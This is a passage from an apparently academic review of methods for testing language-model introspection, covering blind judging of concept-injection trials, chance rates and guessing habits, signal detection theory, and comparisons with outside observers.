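The instructions for the AI judges in the main injection experiments included the target. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored Lindsey's trials, received the injected word, and Claude 3 Haiku, which scored Lederman and Mahowald's, received it under the label "TARGET CONCEPT". Both judges could also accept related concepts.

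Vague replies are a problem when the judge knows the answer. In one of Lindsey's published examples, he injected "secrecy" and Opus 4.1 reported a thought "perhaps related to concealment, hiddenness, or privacy". That matches "secrecy" well, but it also matches "masquerades", another of the 50 concepts, fairly well, and a judge who had been told that "masquerades" was the target might well have accepted it. In many other replies the model names the exact word, but the success rate combines both kinds, so it does not show how many hits depend on lenient judging.

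Control trials do not correct for a lenient standard for names, because they have no target for the model's answer to resemble. Such a standard can therefore add successes on the injection trials without adding any false positives.

Lederman and Mahowald write that their grader was "sometimes overly permissive", and for the prompt-only experiment they had a program search each reply for the concept word instead. Expectations can't bias this search, and it gives the same result every time. However, it misses synonyms and counts replies in which the model denies an injection but happens to use the word, as Opus 4.1 did when it wrote that the ocean remained calm. The table above therefore reports mentions, not correct identifications.

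In Lindsey's second experiment, a judge matched the model's words to a list of ten candidates. The judge was blind, since nothing in the list indicated which concept Lindsey had injected. The model's answers were at most five tokens long, so they gave the judge little other information. The same method would work for the main experiment.

### A blind scoring procedure

A blind procedure for scoring names could run as follows:

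1. Before the experiment, fix the list of concepts and remove near-duplicates. Lindsey's 50 words include both "snow" and "frosts", which even a careful judge could confuse.
2. From each reply that claims detection, copy out only the words that say what the thought is about. Whoever does this, a person or a program, must not know the target.
3. Give a judge this answer and ten candidate concepts in random order, namely the target and nine decoys drawn at random from the same list. The judge must choose one.
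4. Judge every answer in a new conversation, with no file name, trial number, layer or strength attached. If a judge sees a whole series and knows that each concept occurs once, it can match some answers by elimination.

If the experimenter also draws the targets at random, an answer with no information about the target will score a hit one time in ten, however vague it is.

Choosing from ten candidates is a fairly easy task, and a researcher may prefer to ask whether an answer matches a concept at all. This requires an estimate of how often the judge would accept a wrong concept. To get one, the judge can assess every answer against every concept used in the experiment, still without knowing which pairs are real. Let $m(r_i, c_j)$ be 1 if the judge accepts answer $r_i$ as a match for concept $c_j$, and 0 if not. If $c_i$ is the concept injected on trial $i$, the number of hits in $n$ trials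 is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m(r_i, c_i).$$

A computer then shuffles the targets among the trials, counts the hits again, and repeats this several thousand times. The average of these counts is the number of hits to expect if the answers were unrelated to the targets. The share of shuffles with at least $H$ hits is the p-value.

Suppose a judge scores 50 answers, one for each of 50 concepts, and finds 10 hits. If the average answer matches 3 of the 50 concepts by the judge's standard, shuffling the targets will produce 3 hits on average, so 10 is well above chance. If the judge is so lenient that the average answer matches 10 concepts, shuffling will produce 10 hits on average, and the result is no better than chance. Leniency raises the hit count for both real and shuffled targets, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance how strict the judge should be.

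Shuffling has the same limitation as Rhine's test with the cut packs of cards. It breaks every connection between the injected concept and the answer, including those that run through the vector and the model's earlier words. A score well above the shuffled average therefore shows that the answers contain information about the concept, but not that the model got it by introspection.

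## Guessing habits and the true chance rate

A guesser who knows nothing about the target has a nominal chance rate of one in five with five symbols and one in 50 with 50 concepts. These rates can be misleading even when no information about the target leaks, because people and language models don't guess every option equally often.

### A radio audience with shared habits

In the autumn of 1937, the Zenith Radio Company broadcast a telepathy test across the United States. Ten people in a Chicago studio concentrated on whatever a roulette wheel had selected, such as black or white, heads or tails, or one of Rhine's card symbols, and listeners mailed in their guesses. According to *Radio*, Time's report on the tests, listeners sent about 1,250,000 guesses, of which 572,873 were correct, compared with 568,215 expected by chance. The excess is less than half a percentage point, but Zenith put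 the odds against coincidence at ten quintillion to one. If the guesses had been independent, the excess would be more than eight standard deviations above chance.

Louis Goodfellow, one of the psychologists who ran the test, noticed that he could predict the guesses. Poundstone's *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* describes how Goodfellow asked students, shoppers and businesspeople to make up a sequence of five heads or tails, without mentioning telepathy. Seventy-eight percent started with heads. When people chose among the five card symbols, 35 percent started with the circle. Radio listeners also avoided sequences that looked too regular, sending in HHTHT almost 30 times as often as TTTTT.

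These habits hardly changed from week to week, so the score depended on which sequence the wheel produced. When it gave circle, cross, cross, circle, cross, the majority was right about every symbol. When it gave five circles and then a cross, the majority was wrong about four of the six. Ten of the 15 sequences happened to be popular guesses.

Parapsychologists call this the *stacking effect*. Kennedy, in Psi Encyclopedia's *Dealing with the Stacking Effect*, imagines three people who all guess the first of two possible targets. The probability of three hits is 1/8 if each person has a separately drawn target, but 1/2 if they share one, because then they are all right or all wrong. The expected hit rate is 50 percent either way, but extreme results are much more common when people share a target.

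Very slight agreement among listeners is enough to explain Zenith's result. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 15 broadcasts had five two-way choices, with about 16,700 guesses per choice. If the guesses were independent, the standard deviation of the total number of hits would be about 560. If 53 percent of listeners favored the same option on each choice, the standard deviation would be about 4,400, and the actual excess of 4,658 hits would be unremarkable.

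T. N. E. Greville published a correction for the stacking effect in 1944. It usually gives less significant results than the simple formula, but it relies on approximations that do not always hold. Kennedy recommends simulation instead. A computer draws new targets the same way the original experiment did, typically 10,000 to 50,000 times, and scores the original guesses against each set.

The problem also arises in experiments on models whenever many trials share a concept. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, injected each concept into Qwen 75 times. All 75 answers came from one model with one set of habits, so the 61,575 trials may contain much less information than the same number of trials with separately drawn targets. A simulation should keep the trials for each concept together, for example by scoring every answer given under "bread" as if the target were "snow". If the experimenter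 draws a new target for every trial, with all targets equally likely, no guessing habit can raise the expected hit rate or make the total number of hits more variable than the simple formula gives.

### Decks that run out, and feedback

Rhine's deck contains exactly five copies of each symbol, so the cards are not independent of one another. Without feedback, every way of guessing still averages five hits per deck, but the spread depends on how the subject guesses. A subject who says "star" 25 times gets exactly five hits every time. According to *Card Guessing with Partial Feedback* (2020), the spread is largest for a subject who calls each symbol exactly as often as it occurs in the deck. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is then 4.17 per deck, compared with 4 if the cards were independent. Using the larger variance lowers Linzmayer's score only from 6.7 to 6.6 standard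 deviations above chance.

Feedback matters much more, because it lets a subject count cards. Diaconis, Graham and Spiro (2020), in *Guessing about Guessing*, give the expected number of hits per deck for a subject who uses the best possible strategy:

- 5 with no feedback;
- 6.65 if the subject learns after each guess whether it was right;
- 8.65 if the subject sees each card after guessing it.

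Linzmayer averaged 6.73 hits per deck, which would be an ordinary score for an expert card counter who was told after each guess whether it was right. Pearce made 386 hits in 1,000 calls, or 9.65 per deck, which is more than the expected score of a perfect counter who saw each card after guessing it. Pearce's average is an exception to the remark by Diaconis and colleagues that recorded ESP scores "essentially never exceeded 8.65".

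Few people use the best strategy. Comparing their scores with 6.65 or 8.65 would therefore be too strict, and comparing them with 5 would be too generous. Diaconis recommends *skill-scoring*, which takes into account what the subject knew before each guess:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (Z_i - p_i),$$

where $Z_i$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and $p_i$ is the probability that guess $i$ would be right by chance, given all the earlier guesses and feedback. In his example, a subject guesses her way through ten numbered cards, learns each time whether she was right, and gets three hits. Her probabilities add up to 1.09, so her score is 1.91. Without ESP, the expected score is zero for any strategy.

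Suppose a researcher showed a model the list of 50 concepts from Lindsey's injection trials, injected each once in a single long conversation, and revealed the answer after every trial. A model without introspection could always name an unused concept and would average $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{50} \approx 4.5$ hits, instead of the 1 expected if it ignored the revealed answers. Lindsey's trials avoid this problem because each is a separate conversation.

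### Calculating the chance rate

If guesses are unrelated to targets, the expected hit rate depends only on how often each concept occurs as a target and as a guess. Let $t_c$ be the share of trials on which concept $c$ is the target, and $g_c$ the share of guesses that name it. Then

$$\text{expected chance hit rate} = \sum_c t_c\, g_c.$$

With $k$ equally frequent targets, this sum is at most $1/k$, however uneven the guesses are, and it is lower if some guesses fall outside the list. It exceeds $1/k$ only when the targets are uneven too and the guesses favour the more frequent ones. This is what happened in the letter-guessing experiment that Edgeworth analysed, where a person made up the targets. Suppose two people both choose the circle 35 percent of the time and split their other choices equally among the remaining four symbols. They will agree on

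$$0.35^2 + 4 \times 0.1625^2 \approx 22.8\%$$

of trials instead of 20 percent. Over 1,500 trials that is 42 extra hits, or 2.7 standard deviations, without any telepathy.

The shuffling procedure described for blind judges, called a *permutation test*, estimates the same quantity from the data. If a hit requires an exact match, the average hit rate over all possible shuffles equals the sum above. Unlike the formula alone, the test also shows how much the score varies by chance.

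Both shares must come from the trials the researcher scores. Suppose the researcher counts only replies that claim detection, and the model claims detection more often for "bread" than for "dust". "Bread" then makes up more than one in 50 of the scored targets, even if the experimenter injected all 50 equally often. If the mix of targets and the guessing habits differ between layers or strengths, the shuffling should stay within each setting.

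### Apples

Models can have much stronger guessing habits than Zenith's listeners did. When Qwen claimed to detect an injection and named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, or 74.8 percent. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent. But the word makes up only 0.003 percent of the words in the frequency database that Lederman and Mahowald used.

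Even excluding "apple" guesses, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. They averaged 4.06 versus 3.70 on a five-point concreteness scale, and 6.59 versus 5.79 on a nine-point pleasantness scale. Llama's wrong guesses showed the same tendencies and were also more common words. Lindsey reports a similar preference in the helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 4. When this model claimed to detect a thought on control trials, it most often named "apple" or "elephant", but it also named "umbrella", "carousel" and many others. No vector was active on those trials, so these guesses came from the model's own habits.

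Lederman and Mahowald argue that if models had access to the content of an injection, their wrong guesses would be related to it. The scoring partly explains why the wrong guesses seem unrelated, because their lenient judge was told to mark a guess "wrong" only if it had no connection to the concept, which excludes most near misses. But the scoring doesn't explain why one unrelated word, "apple", is so common among the wrong guesses, so its frequency is still good evidence that Qwen often claims detection without knowing the concept.

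The habit depends heavily on the wording of the question. Lederman and Mahowald measured the probability that each model would begin its reply with "apple" when they injected nothing:

| Request | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Name a word." | 96.9% | 0.01% |
| "Say a word, any word." | 68.0% | below 0.01% |
| "Name a noun, any noun." | 35.2% | below 0.01% |
| "Say a word." | 21.3% | 0.01% |
| "Pick a random word." | 2.4% | below 0.01% |
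| "What word are you thinking of?" | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Llama almost never produced "apple" in reply to these requests, but "apple" was still its most common wrong guess under injection. So a researcher can't assume that guessing habits measured with one question hold for another. The shares $g_c$ should come from the guesses in the experiment itself.

Suppose that "apple" were one of 50 equally frequent targets, and that a model with no information about the target named it in 74.8 percent of its guesses. This habit alone would produce hits on $0.02 \times 0.748 \approx 1.5$ percent of all guesses. If "apple" were the target on a fifth of the trials, the habit would produce hits on about 15 percent.

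"Apple" is not among Lindsey's 50 words or Lederman and Mahowald's 821. A lenient judge could still accept it for "banana", "cherry" or "fruit", which are on the longer list. If the judge accepted it for ten of the 821 words, the habit of guessing "apple" would add hits on about 0.9 percent of guesses, too few to matter much.

Because Lindsey drew the concepts at random, no guessing habit could produce more than one exact hit in 50 trials on average. Opus 4.1 succeeded about ten times in 50. Guessing cannot explain that rate, but a leak could, because an active vector makes the model more likely to output the concept's name. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection* (2026), call this effect "concept output bias".

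### Sensitivity and threshold in yes-or-no answers

When the question is only whether anything was injected, the relevant guessing habit is how readily the model says yes. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to analyse perception experiments, separates this readiness from the ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

Imagine that every trial gives the model some amount of internal evidence for an injection. On control trials, the evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On injection trials, it follows a curve of the same width with a higher mean, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the model's *sensitivity*. The model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds its *response threshold*, $k$. If $H$ is the share of injection trials with a yes and $F$ is the false-positive rate, then

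$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad k = -\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it.

Two models can have the same sensitivity and very different hit rates:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Response threshold | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Yes on injection trials | 30.9% | 77.3% |
| Yes on control trials | 2.3% | 22.7% |
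| Difference | 28.6 points | 54.6 points |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Model B appears far better at detecting injections, but it only has a lower threshold for answering yes. Subtracting the false positives, as in Lindsey's net score, does not remove the difference between the models' scores. Training can also shift this threshold, so a higher hit rate after training does not by itself show greater sensitivity.

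*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model that always says yes has a sensitivity ($d'$) of zero. But $d'$ does not show why a model says yes more often on injection trials. If the injected vector itself makes the model more likely to say "yes", that also raises $d'$.

The equal bell curves are also an assumption. Suppose a model clearly notices one injection in five and doesn't notice the others at all. Its $d'$ is 1.7 if it says yes on 0.5 percent of the remaining trials, but falls to 0.5 if it says yes on 20 percent of them, even though it notices the same number of injections in both cases.

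Opus 4.1 answered yes to Lindsey's question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" on 42 percent of injection trials and 20 percent of control trials. In signal detection theory, that is a $d'$ of only 0.64. Under the all-or-nothing account, the model noticed $(0.42 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20) = 27.5$ percent of the injections. This is no worse than its 20 percent success rate with the original prompt, though success there also required naming the injected concept correctly. A researcher could test which account fits better by telling the model that 10, 50 or 90 percent of trials contain an injection and seeing how the two yes-rates change together.

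### When there are no false positives

When the false-positive rate is zero, $\Phi^{-1}(F)$ is minus infinity, and the formula gives infinite sensitivity. A common remedy is to count half a false positive, which replaces 0 out of $n$ with $1/(2n)$. Likewise, a perfect hit rate becomes $1 - 1/(2n)$.

The value of $d'$ then depends on the number of control trials. At layer 30, Qwen claimed detection on 53.9 percent of injection trials and on none of 30 control trials, which gives a $d'$ of 2.2. With no false claims on 300 control trials, the same hit rate would give 3.0. Ferrara trained a model to report changes to its activations, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered trials correctly. His reported $d'$ of 5.15 is what the half-count gives for a perfect score on 100 trials of each kind. A perfect score on 1,000 of each would give 6.58, so the 5.15 reflects the size of the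 test and does not precisely measure the model's sensitivity.

Reporting the counts and also calculating $d'$ from the upper bound on the false-positive rate is more informative. For Qwen, this bound is 9.5 percent, so $d'$ is at least 1.4 at layer 30 if the hit rate is treated as exact. At layer 80, Qwen claimed detection on 3.6 percent of injection trials. There, $d'$ is 0.3 using the half-count and −0.5 using the upper bound, so the data do not show whether Qwen could tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

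Another solution is to use a graded score, such as the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no", and calculate the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen injection trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen control trial, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 if the model cannot tell the two kinds of trial apart and 1 if it always can, and it can be calculated even if the model never gives a false positive.

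A graded score can also pick up a difference that yes-or-no answers miss. One of the models Ferrara tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial he could score, so the AUROC for its answers was exactly 0.5. But it tended to state lower confidence in that answer when he had altered its activations, and the AUROC for its stated confidence was 0.647.

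## Comparing the model with an outside observer

In a card test, the natural comparison is a guesser who knows nothing about the cards. When a model answers questions about itself, an outsider often already knows things like how models usually reply or which sentences most readers would find immoral. This general knowledge can raise a score well above chance without any introspection.

### People and their observers

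Psychologists first found this problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers compared articles of clothing in a row and chose the rightmost about four times as often as the leftmost. They attributed their choice to the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

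In another study, subjects saw lists of words, some of which made particular answers to later questions more likely. The researchers asked the subjects which words had influenced them, and asked outside observers to guess. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *The limits of introspection*, the observers' guesses did not correlate with the words' real effects but correlated strongly with what the subjects believed.

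Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by applying general theories about what causes what. When the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, these theories lead people to name it correctly, but an observer with the same theories would name it too. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon disputed this conclusion, and Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats the dispute as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Comparing people with observers is useful whichever side was right.

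If a model predicts its own choices correctly on 140 of 200 questions, and an observer who has read some of its earlier answers also gets 140, the 70 percent is no evidence of introspection. The relevant figure is the model's accuracy minus the observer's, reported alongside both accuracies. In the word-list study, both groups did badly, so the tie shows only that neither knew the causes. If the model and the observer both scored 98 percent, the test would have almost no room to show an advantage.

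Both should answer the same questions, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right can separate them. If the model alone is right on $b$ questions and the observer alone on $c$, the margin lies about

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

standard deviations from zero. Suppose the stranger gets 124 right, so the margin is 8 percentage points. With $b = 28$ and $c = 12$, that is 2.5 standard deviations. With $b = 58$ and $c = 42$, it is only 1.6, although neither accuracy has changed.

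### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues used GPT-4o as an outside observer of Llama 3.1 70B. They fine-tuned Llama (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They then trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. The test questions came from datasets excluded from this training, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also swapped the two models' roles.

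| Behaviour to predict | Model's own accuracy | Observer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own ordinary replies better than the other model did, so the advantage cannot come from one of them being better at prediction in general. More data would not have helped the observer much, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples. With enough questions, even a negligible margin can be statistically significant. GPT-3.5, for example, beat its observer by only 0.8 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.002.

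A further experiment tested whether the models had merely memorised facts about themselves. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that could already predict itself and changed how it replied by training it on 1,000 examples of another model's behaviour, none of which asked for a prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent, so the predictions had largely followed the change.

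Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about a long reply, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but point out that the model would only be using an ordinary answer it had computed, without representing that answer as a state of its own.

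Before training, GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6 percent, only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. The result is therefore evidence that models can learn to predict themselves in this way, but it doesn't show much about whether they do so without training.

### Observers that are nearly identical

Llama and GPT-4o differ in much more than their access to Llama's internal states. If each model predicts Llama's replies by working out what it would say itself, Llama will be the most accurate, because no other model's replies are as similar to Llama's. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore argues that the observer should resemble the model as closely as possible.

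They tested 21 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. For each pair they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences themselves:

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The other, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, comes from asking the model which sentence is better, or whether each is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers. If model A can introspect on its own probabilities, its $\Delta\text{Meta}$ should correlate more strongly with its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ than with the $\Delta\text{Direct}$ of a similar model B.

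Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Their observers included copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random seed used for training, and a model's answers predicted such a copy's probabilities about as well as the model's own. Only clearly unrelated models did significantly worse, with a correlation 0.03 lower. They also found no extra effect of being the same model in a regression that adjusted for the similarity between two models' direct preferences. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where shared knowledge of the right answer could not explain agreement between models.

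This is good evidence that answers about grammar need not come from self-knowledge, but the test would have had trouble detecting introspection. Suppose a model's answers really were a noisy reading of its own probabilities, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two, and the noise had nothing to do with any other model. Their correlation with model B's probabilities would then be

$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B) = \rho \times r(\Delta\text{Direct}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B).$$

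This is linear in the similarity of the two models, and a model's similarity to itself is 1. A regression that adjusts for similarity would therefore show no extra effect of being the same model, even though every answer came from the model's own probabilities. The simpler comparison with near-identical copies avoids this problem, but the expected difference is small. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. With $\rho = 0.25$ and a copy whose similarity is 0.9, the expected advantage is only 0.025.

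The questions are also about English rather than the model, so a model with access to its own probabilities might still answer from what it has learned about grammar. Repeating Binder and colleagues' experiment with a near-identical copy as the observer would test their result more directly. Even a tie would be hard to interpret, though, because the copy could predict the model's behavior as well as the model does even if both can introspect.

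### A definition based on the cost of computation

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection than Comșa and Shanahan's. Theirs requires only an accurate report with a causal link to the state. Under the stricter definition, a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than a third party could get without using more computation. Song, Lederman and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

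They applied this to Comșa and Shanahan's own example, sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. None of these accuracies was better than chance, so this is another case in which the model and the observer both did badly. The result gives no sign of privileged access, but it cannot show how a model would compare with an observer on a task that either could do.

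The reference to computation solves a problem with the idea of privileged access. Unless someone intervenes, a model's parameters and the preceding text fully determine its activations. An outsider with a copy of the model and enough computing power could recalculate all of them, so no fact about them is absolutely private. *In-Context Neurofeedback* limits the observer to the model's input and output texts but does not specify how much the observer may compute from them.

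The information available to the observer matters just as much. If the observer can read the model's activations, a simple classifier that uses a few thousand multiplications may be more accurate than any of the model's own reports. Hardly any report could then count as introspection under a strict reading of the definition. A useful comparison has to specify the observer's information, its training examples and how much computation it can use.

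### Learning labels computed from activations

In the labelling test of Ji-An and colleagues, the right answer is a fact about the model's activations. The test resembles biofeedback, in which people watch a signal from their own bodies and learn to influence it. The sentences describe moral or immoral acts in the first person. For each one, the researchers average the activations at layer $\ell$ over all tokens, giving $\bar h_\ell$, and calculate a score along a chosen direction $w_\ell$:

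$$a = w_\ell^{\top}\bar h_\ell.$$

The label is 1 if the score is above the median and 0 otherwise. The prompt describes these labels to the model as a score of "the activation of your brain".

One kind of direction, the morality direction, comes from a classifier trained to tell moral from immoral sentences from the model's activations. Others are *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked by how much of the variation they account for. Llama 3.1 8B learned the morality direction fastest. It did better on early components than on later ones, and its accuracy rose with the number of examples. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the model can monitor some parts of its activations but not others.

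They also compared the model with what they called an ideal observer, a classifier with access to all the activations. The classifier did much better than the model, so the labels were easy to predict from the activations. They did not compare the model with an observer that had access only to the input.

### What the input alone gives away

Singh and colleagues argue that such a test can show privileged access only if the labels depend on something in the activations that nobody could recover from the input alone. In practice, the labels should be hard to predict from the input and easy to predict from the activations. The morality labels are too easy to predict from the input. Someone who sees that "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" has one label and "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" has the other can predict the labels of further sentences without knowing anything about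 Llama.

To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral and immoral labels at random before training the classifier, or probe. The probe still picked out a direction in the activations, and the labels for new sentences still depended on the model's activations along it, but the direction was now unrelated to morality. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were well above chance with the original labels, but their accuracy fell close to the majority-class rate (the accuracy of always giving the more common label) with the shuffled ones.

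For the principal components, the researchers trained probes on the numbers that enter the model's first layer, averaged over each sentence. A token has the same numbers there in every sentence, so the average reflects which words a sentence contains but not how they fit together. The probes learned from 100 to 400 labelled sentences, and the model had the same number of examples in its prompt. The probes matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. On these labels, the model did about as well as an observer given only the words, and much worse than one given the activations.

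### Competing beliefs

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, uses a similar design for conflicts between what a model has learned and the information in its prompt. For example, the prompt might include the false statement that George Auriol worked in London (he worked in Paris), followed by a question about where he worked.

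To measure how strongly each answer is present, the researchers save the activations $h_t^\ell$ at every layer $\ell$ while the model writes token $t$ of its reply. They insert each set in place of the last word of a new prompt, "Sure, I will tell you about x", and check whether the continuation mentions the answer $b$. *Belief dominance* is the share of insertions for which it does:

$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{TL}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi(h_t^\ell, b),$$

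where $\psi$ is 1 if $b$ appears and 0 if not, $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $L$ the number of layers. The researchers sort these values into three groups, show the model 30 labelled examples and ask it to predict the group for a new case.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Singh and colleagues compare the published accuracies with those of probes that receive only the input embeddings of two names. One probe receives the subject and the false answer (George Auriol and London), and the other receives the true and false answers (Paris and London). In the table, "natural" means that the three groups in the test data kept their original proportions, and "balanced" means that each group made up a third of the data, so chance accuracy is 0.33.

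| Test data and predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural: the model | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Natural: probe, subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Natural: probe, both answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Balanced: the model | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Balanced: probe, subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
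| Balanced: probe, both answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Both probes score higher than the model in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names indicate how often a person or place appears in text, which affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how easily a prompt can override it. Much of Llama's 0.54 for the false answer came from the unequal groups. With balanced groups, it scores 0.39, not far above chance.

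However, the probes had the advantage of training on 450 cases, which the researchers then balanced by repeating cases from the smaller groups, while the model saw 30. The comparison shows that a probe can predict the labels from the names alone as accurately as the model did, but it does not show that 30 examples would have been enough to learn this. But the model had already learned a great deal about the names from its training. Training a probe on the same 30 examples would make the comparison more equal, and plotting probe accuracy for training sets of 30 to 450 cases would show how much the extra data mattered.

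Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer. The model then predicted a higher dominance for that answer and a lower one for the true answer, which shows that the vector influenced the prediction. Singh and colleagues do not accept this as evidence of monitoring, because changing the model's representation of a name would also change the prediction if the model was estimating dominance from the names.

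### What failure on an arbitrary direction means

With shuffled labels, the morality result is no longer evidence of privileged access, but the resulting low accuracy does not prove that the model has no access to its activations. People can notice that they are hungry without being able to report a random weighted sum of their neurons' activity. Ji-An and colleagues had already concluded that models can report only a small part of their activations, and a random direction would mostly fall outside that part.

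There is also a simpler reason why a model might fail. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B contain 4,096 numbers per token, and the prompt held at most 499 labelled sentences. Even a learner that could read every activation might not be able to work out an arbitrary direction from so few examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the activations varied equally and independently in all 4,096 dimensions. A simple learner could estimate the direction by adding up the activations of the sentences with label 1 and subtracting those with label 0. After $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between its estimate and the true direction would be about

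$$c \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n/\pi}{2n/\pi + d}},$$

and it would label a new sentence correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(c)/\pi$. For $n = 499$ and $d = 4{,}096$, this is about 59 percent. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figure could be quite different, but accuracy close to the majority-class rate is less surprising when perfect access might yield so little.

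Singh and colleagues addressed this with a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts much longer prompts, so they could include enough examples. Accuracy on the shuffled labels was still low. A shortage of examples is therefore a less likely explanation, although learning from thousands of examples in a prompt is itself difficult. A classifier trained on the activations and the same examples would show what accuracy was possible. If it scored 90 percent and the model scored 50, the model would be failing to use information it had, but if both scored 55, the test would provide almost no evidence about access.

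Singh and colleagues claim only that the published results can be explained without privileged access. They leave open whether a better version of the test could show such access. That version would use directions that affect the model's processing but cannot be inferred from the words of a sentence.

### Choosing a fair observer

The result can depend on what the observer knows. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between refrigerators. Each person was randomly assigned weights for how much they cared about five attributes. The models never saw these weights in training, but when asked, they gave estimates that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Estimates from the original models, before this training, had correlations of only 0.10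 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights.

This is a clear advantage over an observer that knows only the question. An observer that could watch the models choose would do much better, because it could work out the weights from enough choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. Binder and colleagues gave their observer this kind of record of past behaviour. The two designs therefore support different claims. Plunkett and colleagues show that the reports do not come from common sense about refrigerators, while Binder and colleagues show that self-prediction can be better than learning from past behaviour.

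A researcher can avoid relying on one choice by testing several observers on the same items:

- One that always gives the most common answer.
- A simple classifier that sees only the input, with the same examples as the model.
- A different language model with the same prompt and examples, and again after fine-tuning on many more.
- A classifier that reads the activations, to show what accuracy is possible.

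A claim of privileged access should be based on how far the model outperforms the best observer without access to its activations. Ferrara planned to compare the model with a family of observers that see only text. However, the margins he reports are over one of the weaker observers, the same model with no examples or extra training, and he had not yet calculated the highest score in the family. A stronger observer could reduce these margins. Researchers should also choose the best observer on one set of items and score it on another, since the highest of several scores on a single set will partly reflect luck.

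*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes that when a model has been trained to report on its activations, researchers train a different model to predict the first one's responses. The paper says that without such a comparison, its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models that have not been trained to report on their activations.

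Concept injection needs a simpler observer. Someone who sees only the prompt can do no better than chance, however much data or computing power they have. Singh and colleagues accept that the design meets their condition for privileged access. They object that the model may detect only that something is unusual, and they test this by adding trials with a manipulated prompt.

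## Whether any disturbance makes the model say yes

A steering vector adds a concept to a model's computation but also disturbs it, and the disturbance may make the model say yes more often to any question. After an injection, such a model would correctly claim to detect an injected thought, but it would also be more likely to say yes when asked whether the Earth is flat.

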